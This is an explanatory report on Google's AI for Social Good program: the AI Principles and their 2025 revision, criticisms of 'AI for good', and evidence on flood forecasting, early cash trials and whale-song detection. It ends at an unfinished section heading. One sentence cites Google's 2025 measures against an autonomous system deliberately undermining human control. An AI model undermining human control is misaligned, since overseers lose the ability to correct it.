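# Google's AI for Social Good program and Google.org's role in it

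## What Google launched in 2018 and what it meant by beneficial AI

Google announced its AI for Social Good program on 29 October 2018 at its offices in Sunnyvale, California. The program combined existing Google research projects, including flood forecasting and the detection of whale sounds, with the AI Impact Challenge, a new competition offering $25 million in grants to outside organizations. Google's research division, under Jeff Dean, built the in-house models. Google.org, the philanthropic arm that Google founded in 2005, ran the competition under its vice president, Jacquelline Fuller.

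The winners would get more than money. In the launch post, Google's *AI for Social Good*, the company also promised them:

- coaching from Google's own AI experts
- credits and consulting from Google Cloud, its business of renting out computing power
- a place in a specialized program of Launchpad Accelerator, its training scheme for start-ups
- further support, planned with DataKind, a nonprofit that does data science for charities

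Nonprofits, academics and social enterprises anywhere could apply, even if they knew little about AI, and Google offered a guide and workshops. VentureBeat reported that the systems built with the grants would be open-source, so anyone could use and change the code. The Associated Press, in *Google's Do-Good Arm Tries to Make Up for Everything Else* (2019), put Google.org's giving at $100 million a year, so the prize pool was about a quarter of one year's grants.

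Google's researchers did the building and Google.org did the funding, though the two roles overlapped somewhat. A product manager who spoke about the flood work at the launch belonged to Google.org's Crisis Response team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google to fund AI ‘social good’ projects with $25M in grants* (2018).

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google had spent much of 2018 in a dispute with its staff over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which it developed AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google then said it would not renew it. About a week later, on 7 June, Pichai published the company's AI Principles.

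The Principles had two halves. The first gave seven objectives, beginning with "Be socially beneficial." Under that heading Google undertook to go ahead with a project where the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides." The other six concerned unfair bias, safety, accountability, privacy, scientific standards and the uses to which others might put Google's technology. The second half named four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

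- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and anything else whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Only the item on weapons came near a flat ban. The first item let Google proceed despite a material risk of harm if the benefits substantially outweighed it, and the last two depended on what counted as accepted. Pichai also said Google would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Still, the list had some effect. *After Its Tough Year in A.I., Google Is Giving $25 Million* (Detrick, 2018) reports that Google withdrew from the bidding for another Pentagon contract in October 2018, partly out of worry that the work would not fit the Principles.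 The Sunnyvale launch followed the same month.

Google later added a warning to its Principles page that the list of excluded uses "may evolve," and on 4 February 2025 it removed the list. It replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions with three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. In its announcement, *Responsible AI*, Google said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies now had their own frameworks, and that "democracies should lead in AI development" amid a global competition for leadership. It did not mention the pledges against the excluded uses. When the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred it to the same post, Fortune (2025) reported. Three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, then wrote to Pichai to ask why the limits had gone and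 whether Google was now developing anything that could be considered a weapon (Office of Senator Markey, 2025).

Google's revised *Our AI Principles* drops the heading "Be socially beneficial" but keeps the weighing of benefits against risks in nearly the same words. It still refers to international law and human rights, but as something for human oversight to "align with" and no longer as a limit on what Google will build.

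After the change, Google announced a contract with the Pentagon for classified military AI in April 2026. On 1 May the US Department of War named it among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Alex Turner fought the deal from inside Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and then left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recounts that its head, Demis Hassabis, insisted the principles "haven't changed." That may be true since February 2025, but they have changed since 2018.

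### Useful applications, not safe systems

Google opened its 2018 launch post by mentioning the movies, with the robot TARS from *Interstellar* and "some far-out superintelligence," meaning an AI far more capable than people, before describing AI "in reality" as "computer programming tools that help us find patterns in complex data." Under that description, the main question is what people use AI for, and the possibility that a system might behave in ways its makers did not intend hardly comes up. Google did not raise that possibility, and the post contains nothing on testing, failures or keeping the systems under human control.

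Google gave five examples of beneficial AI. Two were its own projects, software to search 100,000 hours of Pacific recordings for whales and flood warnings that combined physics-based models with AI. The other three came from outside the company. Harambee Youth Employment Accelerator, in South Africa, had used data analytics and machine learning to match more than 50,000 candidates with jobs, with help from a Google Cloud program. Two high school students in California had built a device to predict which parts of a forest were likely to burn. Ubenwa, a Canadian company, analyzed babies' cries for signs of birth asphyxia, a lack of oxygen during birth.

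Only one figure among the five, Harambee's 50,000, is for people a project had already served, and Google did not say how many of them would have found work anyway. For the whales and the wildfires, Google wrote about what might happen "one day." The announcement described hopes and early results, which is reasonable for a launch.

Google also used "beneficial" elsewhere to describe the problems AI is applied to, rather than the AI itself. In its review of the year's research, Google (2019) discussed the Principles and AI for Social Good in consecutive sections and said it wanted AI applied "to problems that are beneficial to society." *Investing in AI for social good*, a study of European national strategies, lists applying AI to social and environmental challenges as the first and intuitive meaning of "AI for social good," followed by two others. People who work on AI safety often use "beneficial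 AI" instead to mean a system that keeps doing what people want from it even as it becomes very capable.

In 2018, Google addressed safety and human control in the third and fourth of its AI principles. In the third, it promised "appropriately cautious" systems, tests in constrained environments and monitoring after release. In the fourth, it promised "appropriate human direction and control." By 2025, the subject had become much more prominent. In the same announcement that left out the weapons pledge, Google described new measures against "an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control" and wrote that AGI, AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, was "coming into sharper focus."

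### Criticisms of "AI for good"

One charge against the program is ethics washing, in which a company advertises good works or principles instead of accepting limits on harmful work. Reporters raised this suspicion on the first day. SiliconANGLE wrote that the grants might look like a public-relations move, and Dean answered that the program and the controversies were "not really related." VentureBeat wrote that such programs could be good for business, or "for appeasing disgruntled employees."

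The evidence about motive is circumstantial. By Google's account, the projects had been going for "the past few years," so the company did not invent them in response to Maven, though it may well have timed their packaging with Maven in mind. In October 2018, Google could also reasonably answer the charge by pointing to the actual limits it had adopted four months earlier. It dropped those limits in February 2025, and the charge has been harder to dismiss since. In *AI for Good*, Birhane (2026) names Google and Microsoft as companies that promote social-good projects while "powering war," and favors abandoning the term for small, community-run projects that never use it.

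Staff have made the point as well. Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through the electrical grid more efficiently, a project that any list of AI for good would include. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Liguori resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, and told colleagues that AI which helps "decarbonize grids" and protect ecosystems belongs to a "fantasy world." None of this makes a flood warning less accurate, but it does affect how much credit Google should get for the warning when people judge the rest of what it does.

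A different complaint is that nobody has said what "good" means. Ben Green, then a doctoral student at Harvard, made it in *"Good" isn't good enough*, at a 2019 workshop also called AI for Social Good. He argued that computer scientists rely on vague notions of which parts of society are good or bad, and that they proceed like a "greedy algorithm," which always takes the best-looking next step without considering the whole route. A string of small technical improvements can then leave a bad institution in place, or help it run more smoothly.

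Moore (2019), in *AI for Not Bad*, objects to the usual practice of counting a project as good because it deals with an area such as health, climate or poverty, and calls this the domain definition. VentureBeat (2019) published the same objection, naming Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Google's launch fits the description. Dean's examples on stage even included the search for habitable planets outside the solar system, which is good science, though it is hard to say whose problem it solves. Moore proposes that a good project should empower people, address the structural conditions that oppress them, and do at least as well as other measures that use similar resources. People will argue about the first two criteria indefinitely, but the third can be checked, and Google offered no such comparison for any of its five examples.

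Magalhães and Couldry (2021), in *Giving by Taking Away*, go further and treat corporate giving as a way for companies to extend their reach. They read public documents and patent filings on 18 projects and initiatives by Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, and found that these assume social good depends on collecting data about people, is a matter of probabilities, and should fit the company's business. Their main evidence on Google is its report on the applications to the AI Impact Challenge, where the company treated a shortage of data as a barrier and suggested that funders and policymakers use their influence to support data collection and sharing. The report mentioned privacy risks, but Magalhães and Couldry found the mention perfunctory, with no concrete limits on the monitoring of vulnerable people.

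Their argument about profit is weaker for this program. Their Google example is its software for schools, which was not part of AI for Social Good. New Mexico's attorney general accused Google of using that software to mine children's data, a claim Google called "factually wrong". They also left out purely environmental projects, such as work on whales. The part of the program that best fits their argument is probably the cloud credits, because a nonprofit that builds its system on free Google computing has a reason to become a paying customer. They do not show how often that happened.

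The evidence of dependence is firmer for another Google giving program. *The philanthrocapitalism of Google News Initiative* examines Google-funded projects at news organizations in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. It reports that recipients struggled to keep the projects going and came to see Google's initiatives as crucial to their survival. Richey and Fejerskov (2024), in *The Perils of ‘Tech for Good’ Lie in its Politics of Helping*, draw attention to people in poorer countries who work for the technology industry, and suggest that companies expand their humanitarian activities partly to outweigh unjust business practices.

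### Replies from people who want to keep the idea

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *How to Design AI for Social Good*, accept that the field lacked a clear account of its own aim, and they supply one. AI for social good, on their definition, prevents, reduces or resolves problems that harm human life or the natural world, or else enables socially preferable or environmentally sustainable developments. From 27 projects they draw seven factors for designers to consider:

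- requirements that a test could show to be unmet, with deployment widened step by step
- safeguards against people gaming the data behind a prediction
- interventions that suit the people who receive them
- explanations that suit those people too, and openness about purpose
- privacy and consent
- fairness in the particular situation
- room for people to decide for themselves what things mean

Their cases show why the first of these matters. Developers of a system for planning anti-poaching patrols had assumed fairly flat ground, and field trials exposed the mistake. IBM's cancer software, trained on synthetic patient data and tied to American protocols, gave incorrect treatment suggestions and lost doctors' trust. Floridi and colleagues warn that satisfying all the factors does not guarantee a good result. They also think sorting projects into "for social good" and "not for social good"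 is too crude, and they acknowledge that AI will often be the wrong tool.

The other, more practical reply is *AI for social good* (Tomašev, Cornebise and colleagues, 2020), which offers ten guidelines for partnerships between AI researchers and nonprofits. The group that wrote it included staff of DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, Oxfam and several African organizations. The guidelines include setting realistic expectations, using simple solutions where they are enough, choosing a clear goal and the right measure for it, and building lasting partnerships. One of the paper's cases is Shaqodoon, a Somali nonprofit that collects citizens' views of local projects by telephone and wanted to use AI to identify complaints. It expected to have up to 80,000 recordings to train a model on, but only 72 had good labels and a usable format, which was far too few.

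These replies answer much of Green and Moore's criticism. They answer the charge of ethics washing much less fully, because they concern how a project is designed, not how the company behind it behaves. A firm could follow all seventeen recommendations in its flood work and still sell AI to an army. Some of the people who wrote the ten guidelines also worked for companies with a stake in the answer. But critics and defenders have similar views on evidence. Birhane wants governments to demand sound evidence of benefit, and Floridi and colleagues want claims that a test could prove wrong.

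### Precision, recall and randomized trials

Precision is the share of a detection or warning model's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real events that it catches. Suppose a river floods 10 times and a model raises 16 alarms, 8 of them correct. Its precision is 50% (8 of 16) and its recall is 80% (8 of 10). If its operators require stronger evidence before each alarm, it might raise only 6, with 5 correct, which would raise precision to 83% but lower recall to 50%.

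Somebody has to choose between those settings, partly on the basis of money and staff. Magalhães and Couldry describe how Facebook made this choice for a tool that looks for posts about suicide. A lower threshold gave human reviewers more harmless posts to read, while a higher one missed more posts from people who needed help. Facebook hired more reviewers. Magalhães and Couldry object that such systems make it acceptable in advance that some people will go without help. That is true, but telephone hotlines also miss people, usually without a recall figure to show how many.

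A model can have high precision and recall without helping anyone. A flood warning can be correct but reach nobody, or reach people who have no means of leaving. To test whether warnings reduce losses, researchers can run a randomized trial, giving warnings to a random selection of villages and comparing their losses with those of the other villages. With enough villages, random selection makes the two groups similar in other respects, so researchers can attribute a clear difference in losses to the warnings.

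## Flood forecasting, from a pilot in Patna to 150 countries

Google began forecasting floods in 2018 with a pilot around Patna, India, and by March 2026 its forecasts covered rivers in 150 countries. Researchers have tested the accuracy of these forecasts far more than their effects. One randomized trial has produced an early survey on whether the warnings reach people, but there is almost no evidence yet on whether Google's own forecasts reduce people's losses.

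### From river gauges to the weather

The pilot began in September 2018 around Patna, the capital of the state of Bihar. The Indian government provided readings from its river gauges. River levels alone aren't enough to predict whether a village will flood, so Google fed the readings into a physical simulation that uses the river's height and a map of the terrain to calculate where the water will spread.

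This approach needs a gauge. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reports that only a few percent of the world's watersheds have one, and poorer countries tend to publish less river data. Floods are therefore often hardest to forecast in the places most exposed to them.

Google's researchers got around this by predicting a river's flow from the weather, using a kind of neural network called an LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads a series of data in order, here one day at a time, and carries a set of numbers, its memory, from each day to the next. At each step the network calculates how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new day's data to add, and how much of the result to use in its prediction. During training, the software compares the predictions with the rivers' actual flow and adjusts those calculations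 to reduce the error.

An LSTM's memory is useful because a river's level depends on past weather as well as today's rain. Heavy rain may barely raise the river if the soil is dry but can cause a flood if the soil is already soaked, and winter snow may not reach the river until spring. In a conventional model, hydrologists write equations for soil and snow and tune them to each watershed. An LSTM instead learns the effects of soil and snow during training.

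The model in the 2024 paper has two LSTMs. The first processes the previous 365 days of weather, along with fixed facts about the land, and passes its memory to the second, which processes the coming week's weather forecast and produces a range of likely flows for each day. The researchers took the middle of that range and averaged it over three separately trained copies. They trained one model on all the gauged rivers together so that it could learn how weather and land data relate to flow. They could then apply it to rivers without gauges, because weather and land data exist for nearly everywhere. Training took about 10 hours on a single graphics processor.

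### The comparison with GloFAS

Nearing and colleagues had a total of 152,259 years of records from 5,680 gauges. They divided the gauges at random into groups, trained the model on all but one group, tested it on the group left out, and repeated this for each group. The test years were also absent from the training data.

The paper's benchmark was GloFAS, the European Union's global flood forecasting system, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs. Some of GloFAS's scores came from gauges and years that its developers had used to tune it, so the comparison favored GloFAS. ECMWF staff were among the co-authors.

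The researchers grouped floods by return period. A five-year flood is one that a river reaches about once in five years on average. For each gauge they calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 (twice their product, divided by their sum). The score is convenient, but it doesn't show how a model trades false alarms against missed floods. A model with 50% precision and 80% recall and a model with 83% precision and 50% recall both score about 0.62, although the first catches eight floods out of ten and the second only five.

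These were the results for same-day estimates:

| Return period | Gauges where Google's model scored higher | Gauges where it scored at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 64% | 65% |
| 2 years | 70% | 73% |
| 5 years | 60% | 73% |
| 10 years | 49% | 76% |

The many ties for ten-year floods probably occur because a gauge would record only about four such floods over the 38 years of the comparison.

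For floods with return periods of one, two and five years, Google's forecasts five days ahead were at least about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates. This result matters most for warnings, because five days is enough time to move animals or harvest early.

Still, neither system was reliable in the everyday sense. For five-year floods, the average F1 score of Google's model ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific, compared with 0.15 to 0.32 for GloFAS. A model would score 0.20 if it predicted one in five floods and one in five of its alarms were correct. Google's model also had no statistically clear advantage over GloFAS for one-year floods in Africa, or for five- and ten-year floods in Asia, where Google had started forecasting floods.

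The scores above come from the random split and may somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because a gauge in the test group can have a close neighbor in the training data. Nearing and colleagues also tested the model by withholding whole river basins, climate zones or continents.

Google has since replaced this model on Flood Hub, its public forecast website, with one that draws on several weather sources, including an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. Nearing and Cohen report in *The next chapter in flood resilience* that the new model extends the period of reliable forecasts by six days on rivers with gauges but by only one day on rivers without them, which were the subject of the 2024 paper. Google has also released the code, so national agencies can train the model on their own gauge data while keeping control of it. That could help countries that have gauges but do not publish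 the readings.

Coverage grew faster than accuracy on ungauged rivers. Flood Hub served more than 80 countries at the time of the 2024 paper. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) reports that it covers more than 2 billion people in 150 countries.

### Tests by outsiders

ECMWF has built its own LSTM model, AIFL, and compared it with Google's at 1,218 river stations. Google's model did better at 57% of them (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, *AIFL*, 2026). Its median score was 0.678, against 0.636 for AIFL, on a measure of how closely predicted flow follows actual flow, where 1 is perfect. Two of the AIFL researchers had also worked on Google's 2024 paper, but they had little reason to favour Google's model over their own. The comparison covered daily flow in general, though, and a model can predict ordinary flow well and still miss the peaks.

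Taccari and colleagues also tested AIFL with weather forecasts made one to ten days ahead. Its median score fell from 0.66 with one-day forecasts to 0.22 with ten-day forecasts. The score of Google's model may not fall as steeply, but the model depends on weather forecasts in the same way.

A test in Mali was closer to how an aid agency would use the forecasts. The Mali Red Cross releases aid when river levels upstream pass a set threshold, which gives less than four days' notice. *Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub* (Kuipers, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) checked both systems against river measurements and records of flood damage. The team, which included staff of the Netherlands Red Cross, found that the two had similar skill in places that flood often, and that either could probably give more than four days' notice. The damage records were patchy,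 which limits confidence in the result. But Google's advantage over GloFAS in the global study did not clearly hold in Mali.

According to Nearing and Cohen, the Czech Hydrometeorological Institute helped confirm that Google's forecasts are about as good as those of traditional, locally tuned models. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from Google's account of a partnership.

### Flash floods and Groundsource

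Flash floods usually come within six hours of heavy rain and often happen far from any gauge, so there was no worldwide record of them to train a model on. In March 2026 Google released a substitute, a dataset of 2.6 million flood records from 2000 onward. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes how Google used Gemini, its large language model, to create the dataset from news reports.

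The process starts with articles mainly about flooding, in 80 languages, which software translates into English. Gemini then has to do three things with each article:

- decide whether it describes a real flood or only a warning, a policy meeting or a general risk
- work out the date, for instance by reading "last Tuesday" against the date of publication
- identify the place, down to a neighborhood or street if possible, so that mapping software can draw its boundaries

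In a manual check, 60% of the records had both the right place and the right time, and 82% were accurate enough to be useful, for example by giving the correct district or a date within a day of the flood's peak. If that sample is typical, around 470,000 of the 2.6 million records are not accurate enough to use. A model can learn from noisy data when there is a lot of it, so these errors do not necessarily make the dataset unusable. Groundsource also contains 85% to 100% of the severe floods recorded between 2020 and 2026 by GDACS, a disaster-monitoring service of the United Nations and the European Commission.

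Google trained another LSTM on these records to estimate whether a flash flood is likely in an area within the next 24 hours. It makes a forecast for each 20-by-20-kilometer square, but only where more than 100 people live per square kilometer, because news coverage is thinner elsewhere. That resolution may be enough to put a city's emergency services on alert, but it is too coarse to identify which streets to evacuate.

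The accuracy figures are harder to interpret than those for rivers. Zlydenko and Cohen measured precision against Groundsource and recall against GDACS, but published their model's scores only as shaded maps of countries, with a color scale that stops at 50%. Using the same method, they estimated that flash flood warnings from the US National Weather Service have a precision of 44% and a recall of 22%, which means the warnings miss nearly four out of five serious flash floods. They wrote that their model does about as well in many of the countries that flood most often.

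The reported precision is probably lower than the true figure, because a correct alarm counts as false when no newspaper reported the flood. Google's researchers found many such cases when they checked 100 alerts per continent by hand. Recall covers only the severe floods in GDACS, and the map leaves out countries with fewer than 10 of them, including many in Africa. The American comparison is also rough, since the weather service issues warnings for smaller areas and shorter periods than Google's grid. Even modest accuracy may be worth having, because the forecasts are new and cover places that had nothing comparable, but no outside group appears to have tested them yet.

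### Whether the warning arrives

Google's system sends alerts to Android phones in the affected area that have location services switched on. This leaves out most people in rural Bihar, where only about one in five respondents to a 2019 survey of 81 flood-affected villages used a smartphone.

A randomized trial there tests whether volunteers can close the gap. It covers 319 panchayats, local councils that each govern two to five villages. *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool* (Jagnani and Pande, 2019), the trial's registration, describes phone alerts in all 319 panchayats and volunteers in 160 of them, chosen at random. The volunteers, trained by the local disaster relief organization Yuganter, pass on alerts from Google's system by loudspeaker, by phone and from door to door. The research network J-PAL lists Google as a partner in the trial, but not Google.org.

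J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* gives early results from a survey of 634 households after the 2022 flood season. Households in communities with volunteers received an average of 2.37 more alerts (290%) than those with phones alone, which works out at about 3.2 alerts compared with 0.8. They were 27% more likely to receive any alert and 46.5% more likely to receive one before the water reached their area.

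They were also 57% more likely to report highly accurate alerts. Google's forecasts were the same for both groups, so the difference must come from whether or how the warnings reached people. This is good evidence that someone needs to pass on the forecasts sent to phones.

The trial is also meant to measure income, illness and deaths after floods, using a larger panel of about 6,000 households. The registration gives the trial's end date as 31 July 2026, but J-PAL still lists the results as forthcoming. The results will measure what volunteers add to phone alerts, but not directly how much Google's forecasts help, because the alerts covered every community in the trial. So few households had smartphones, however, that many in the comparison group were close to having no warning.

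### Cash before the flood

In its flood work, Google.org has mainly funded programs that send cash along with the warning. "Early disaster warnings are only helpful if they prompt early action," said Alex Diaz, Google.org's head of AI for Social Good, when the International Rescue Committee (2024) announced a $4.6 million Google.org grant. The money went to the committee, a humanitarian aid organization, and to GiveDirectly, a nonprofit that gives cash to poor people, for work in the Nigerian states of Adamawa and Kogi.

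The strongest study of this kind that Google.org has funded is an earlier trial in Adamawa, in northeastern Nigeria. In 2022 the International Rescue Committee and the International Food Policy Research Institute randomly assigned 1,450 households, 725 to each group, to receive 195,000 naira (about $400) either before or after the flood. *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (International Rescue Committee, 2023) reports that households paid early took more precautions, such as harvesting early, storing food and evacuating. They were also less likely to cut meals, borrow or sell livestock to get by. Afterward, 57% of them had invested in assets such as farm tools and animals, compared with 44% of those paid later. *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, 2023) found no significant difference between the two groups in spending on food and other consumption.

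The forecasts in this trial were not Google's. The Star's *Armed with AI and cash, Nigerian farmers act before floods* (2024) describes the pilot as relying on AI, but by the International Rescue Committee's own account, the information came from Nigerian agencies' gauges and rainfall data and from the forecasting platforms GloFAS and FANFAR. The trial is therefore evidence about early cash but not about Flood Hub.

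The trial's comparison also has weaknesses. International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners* explains that the later payment came in November, about two months behind schedule, and the final survey followed in December. The households paid later had only about a month to invest the money, which could explain part of the gap between 57% and 44%. The early payment also did not come entirely before the flooding, since flash floods had already cut off three of the six communities that day. Every household received cash because the researchers thought it would be unethical to leave out families who already qualified for aid, so the trial cannot show how either group would have done without the cash.

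Google's forecasts helped trigger payments in Kogi in 2024. In 2022, with Google.org's support, GiveDirectly had sent cash to more than 6,000 families there, but did so two weeks after the expected flooding. For the 2024 pilot, it chose six wards that flood badly and decided to pay when Flood Hub data indicated that 20% of a community's area would be under water. It used residents' reports of water levels as a check.

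GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) reports that 38,000 people pre-enrolled by phone in two weeks, but only 18,000 of them said they lived in the six wards. After phone calls and visits, staff confirmed about 4,600 people as eligible. They paid 3,250 of them a first installment of $105 between 29 August and 6 October, before the flood peaked on 21 October. The remaining 1,400 or so had to wait for identity checks and were paid on 24 October. The summary at the top of the post wrongly puts all 4,600 payments before the peak.

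All 53 communities in the chosen wards flooded. That supports the choice of wards, but these places had a history of flooding, and the figure doesn't count floods elsewhere that the method might have missed. Flood Hub's river forecasts cover about a week, but the last of the early payments went out 15 days before the peak, so the triggers must have responded to earlier rises in the water. The extra time may have been useful, since GiveDirectly has written that people in its previous pilots said they needed the money more than several days ahead to make full use of it.

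GiveDirectly reports that recipients' weekly income rose from 4,500 to 10,000 naira, and that the share facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7%. These are before-and-after figures with no control group, so seasonal changes, inflation and recovery from the flood could have affected them. Recipients also got a second payment of $210. GiveDirectly gives their median income as $3 a week, so the two payments together come to about two years' earnings, which would likely leave anyone better off regardless of the forecast. 63% of recipients reported lower farm output and 51% had damage to their homes, and it is not known how much worse these figures would have been without early payment.

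Larger agencies have begun to use Flood Hub too. A United Nations plan for floods in Adamawa releases money when forecasts from GloFAS and Flood Hub pass set thresholds, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria’s National After-Activation Review* (2025). In September 2025 the plan released $7 million, and within 72 hours more than 83,500 people had received cash. Google's contribution is unclear, because the World Food Programme attributes the decision to release the money to a GloFAS forecast.

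Evidence that early cash reduces losses is stronger outside Google's program. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The importance of being early*, found that households in Bangladesh that received cash five days before a flood's peak lost fewer assets and were better off three months later. In a randomized trial in Bangladesh and Nepal, Christian, Dunsch and Heirman (2025) found that cash given within days of a flood improved food security and well-being more than the same amount given months later. If Flood Hub's forecasts are good enough to time such payments, similar benefits seem likely, but that is an inference.

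A trial that GiveDirectly planned for 2026 in northern Bangladesh, with part of the money from Google.org, could test it directly. Rest of World's *AI Forecasts Unlock Aid for Farmers Before Floods Strike* describes a design covering more than 100,000 families, with payments of about $85 and four groups:

- cash before the flood
- cash after the flood
- a warning only
- neither cash nor a warning

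Comparing the last two groups would show whether a warning based on Google's forecasts reduces losses by itself. None of the other Google-linked studies can show this. Idris Mollah, who farms leased land on an island in the Jamuna River, told Rest of World that with cash he would store food and strengthen his house. With only a forecast, he said, he would "discuss it with my family and neighbors and do what I can."

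No results from this trial seem to be out. BIGD, a research institute at BRAC University in Dhaka, describes a three-group trial of 8,000 households in the same river basin, also with GiveDirectly's support, in *Improved Early Action Through Precise Targeting, Timely Cash and Early Warning*. That trial may be a smaller version of this one or a separate study, and BIGD lists its findings as forthcoming.

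## Whale recordings and maternal health calls

Google's whale and maternal health projects both address a shortage of staff time. NOAA, the US ocean agency, had more underwater recordings than its scientists could listen to. ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, had more women enrolled than its staff could phone. Google's researchers built models to prioritize which recordings to review and which women to call. As with the flood forecasts, there is better evidence on the quality of the models' selections than on what changed as a result.

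### Finding whale song in a picture

Ann Allen, a research ecologist at NOAA, approached Google in January 2018 with the recordings and 10 hours of labeled examples, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A.I. Is Helping Scientists Understand an Ocean's Worth of Data*. NOAA had been recording with instruments on the seabed since 2005. By 2021 the collection had grown to 187,000 hours from 13 sites.

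Male humpbacks sing long, complex songs. The males at a breeding site all sing much the same song, but it differs between populations and changes from year to year, so software that looks for one fixed pattern doesn't work well.

*Acoustic Detection of Humpback Whales Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (Harvey, 2018) describes how Google's engineers turned the problem into image recognition. Software cuts the sound into slices of about a tenth of a second and measures how loud each pitch is in each slice. It then lays the slices side by side to make a spectrogram, a picture with time from left to right, pitch from bottom to top, and loudness shown by color. A whale's note appears as an arc because it slides up or down in pitch, while the steady hum of a boat appears as a horizontal line.

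The pictures go into ResNet-50, a neural network designed to classify photographs. It passes small filters over each picture to detect simple patterns such as edges, and its later layers combine these into larger shapes. The engineers trained it on clips that people had labeled.

Early versions of the model misclassified the hum of boats and of the recorder's own hard disk as whale sounds. The engineers fixed much of this by dividing the loudness at each pitch by its recent average, which makes a constant hum fade while a moving note stands out. That change cut the error rate by 24%. Averaging the scores over a longer stretch also helped, because a song can last more than 20 minutes and one note usually means another will follow.

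In 2018 people had labeled only 0.2% of the recordings. On 75-second test clips, the model had over 90% precision and recall. Harvey warned that the training and test clips came from similar equipment and surroundings, and the warning was justified. The University of St Andrews' *Development of a Convolutional Neural Network for Humpback Whale Song Detection* describes a student project to retrain the model on Scottish recordings, because it worked well around Hawaii but not in the North Atlantic.

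Allen, Harvey and colleagues (2021) published the peer-reviewed version, *A Convolutional Neural Network for Automated Detection of Humpback Whale Song*. They improved the model through active learning, using its mistakes to guide the next round of labeling. After each round, they picked clips that the model had scored as likely song, aiming for about half to be false alarms. Experts labeled those clips, and the engineers trained the model again. The experts checked 291.8 hours in all, less than 0.2% of the collection.

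The final model had an average precision of 0.97. Unlike the precision in the 2018 post, this figure is averaged over the whole range of recall, from catching only the most obvious songs to catching nearly all of them. On the same test, random scores would have given 0.20, and an older detection method reached 0.74. To map the whales, the researchers set the detection threshold at each site so that about 90% of detections would be correct.

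### Where the humpbacks were

Most of the detections matched what biologists already knew, with song arriving around Hawaii and the Mariana Islands in winter and fading in spring, which is a useful check on the model. Some findings were new, including humpbacks at Pagan, in the Marianas, where nobody had reported them before.

The most surprising result came from Kingman Reef, 1,500 kilometers from the nearest known breeding area, in Hawaii. The model raised so few alarms there that they could all have been mistakes. At three other sites near the equator, most such alarms did turn out to be fish and ships. But people who listened to the Kingman recordings heard faint humpback song on 18 days between December 2011 and March 2012. Allen and colleagues could not tell from one season whether these whales belonged to a returning population or had wandered off course.

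The Kingman results also show how much the accuracy figures depend on how common the song is. In a sample of about 100,000 clips from that season, 706 contained song. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms, more than the number of clips with song. The model's average precision was 0.46 at Kingman, against 0.97 overall, so for rare sounds it mostly shortens the list of clips a person has to check. The older method's average precision was 0.22, but the comparison favored Google's model because the experts had listened to the clips that Google's model scored highest.

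The long record also showed a decline in whale song at Kona, on the island of Hawaii. Up to the 2014–15 season, song filled an average of 90% of the recording time at the yearly peak. From 2015–16 it filled 64%, and the season was 26 days shorter. People counting whales by eye had already noticed a decline, which coincided with a marine heatwave. The model detects only whether a clip contains song, so ten singers count the same as one, and the number of whales may have fallen more steeply than the amount of song.

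Google and NOAA released the humpback model and the recordings, and PAMGuard's *Google Humpback Whale Pacific* makes the model available in free software that marine biologists already use. In 2024 Google released a model that recognizes eight whale species. Google trained Perch, a more general model whose second version came out in 2025, mainly on recordings of birds and other land animals. Perch turns any audio clip into a list of numbers, and a biologist can train a simple classifier on those numbers with a handful of labeled examples. Google's researchers have since reported that this works well for whales, even though Perch's training included almost no underwater sound. If this holds elsewhere, biologists would need less of the expert labeling that the humpback model required.

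### Whether ships slowed down

Google hoped in 2018 that this work would help protect whales from people, including from ship collisions. The 2021 study reports no effect on shipping. It could not have had an immediate one, because the instruments stored their recordings on the seabed and the scientists analyzed them long after the whales had gone.

A live whale warning needs a microphone connected to shore, a fast model and a captain who is willing to slow down. Freethink's *Google built a neural network to warn ships of whales* reports that in a three-month trial in 2017 in the Salish Sea, between Canada and the United States, researchers asked large ships to slow to 11 knots, and 350 of 951 (37%) did. The trial did not use Google's model, but it suggests that most ships would stay above the target speed if slowing down were voluntary.

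Maps of past whale song could help more slowly, by showing regulators where and when to set ship speed limits. The maps would still have gaps because only males sing, so a ship could hit a mother and calf that never appeared in the data.

### Choosing whom to call

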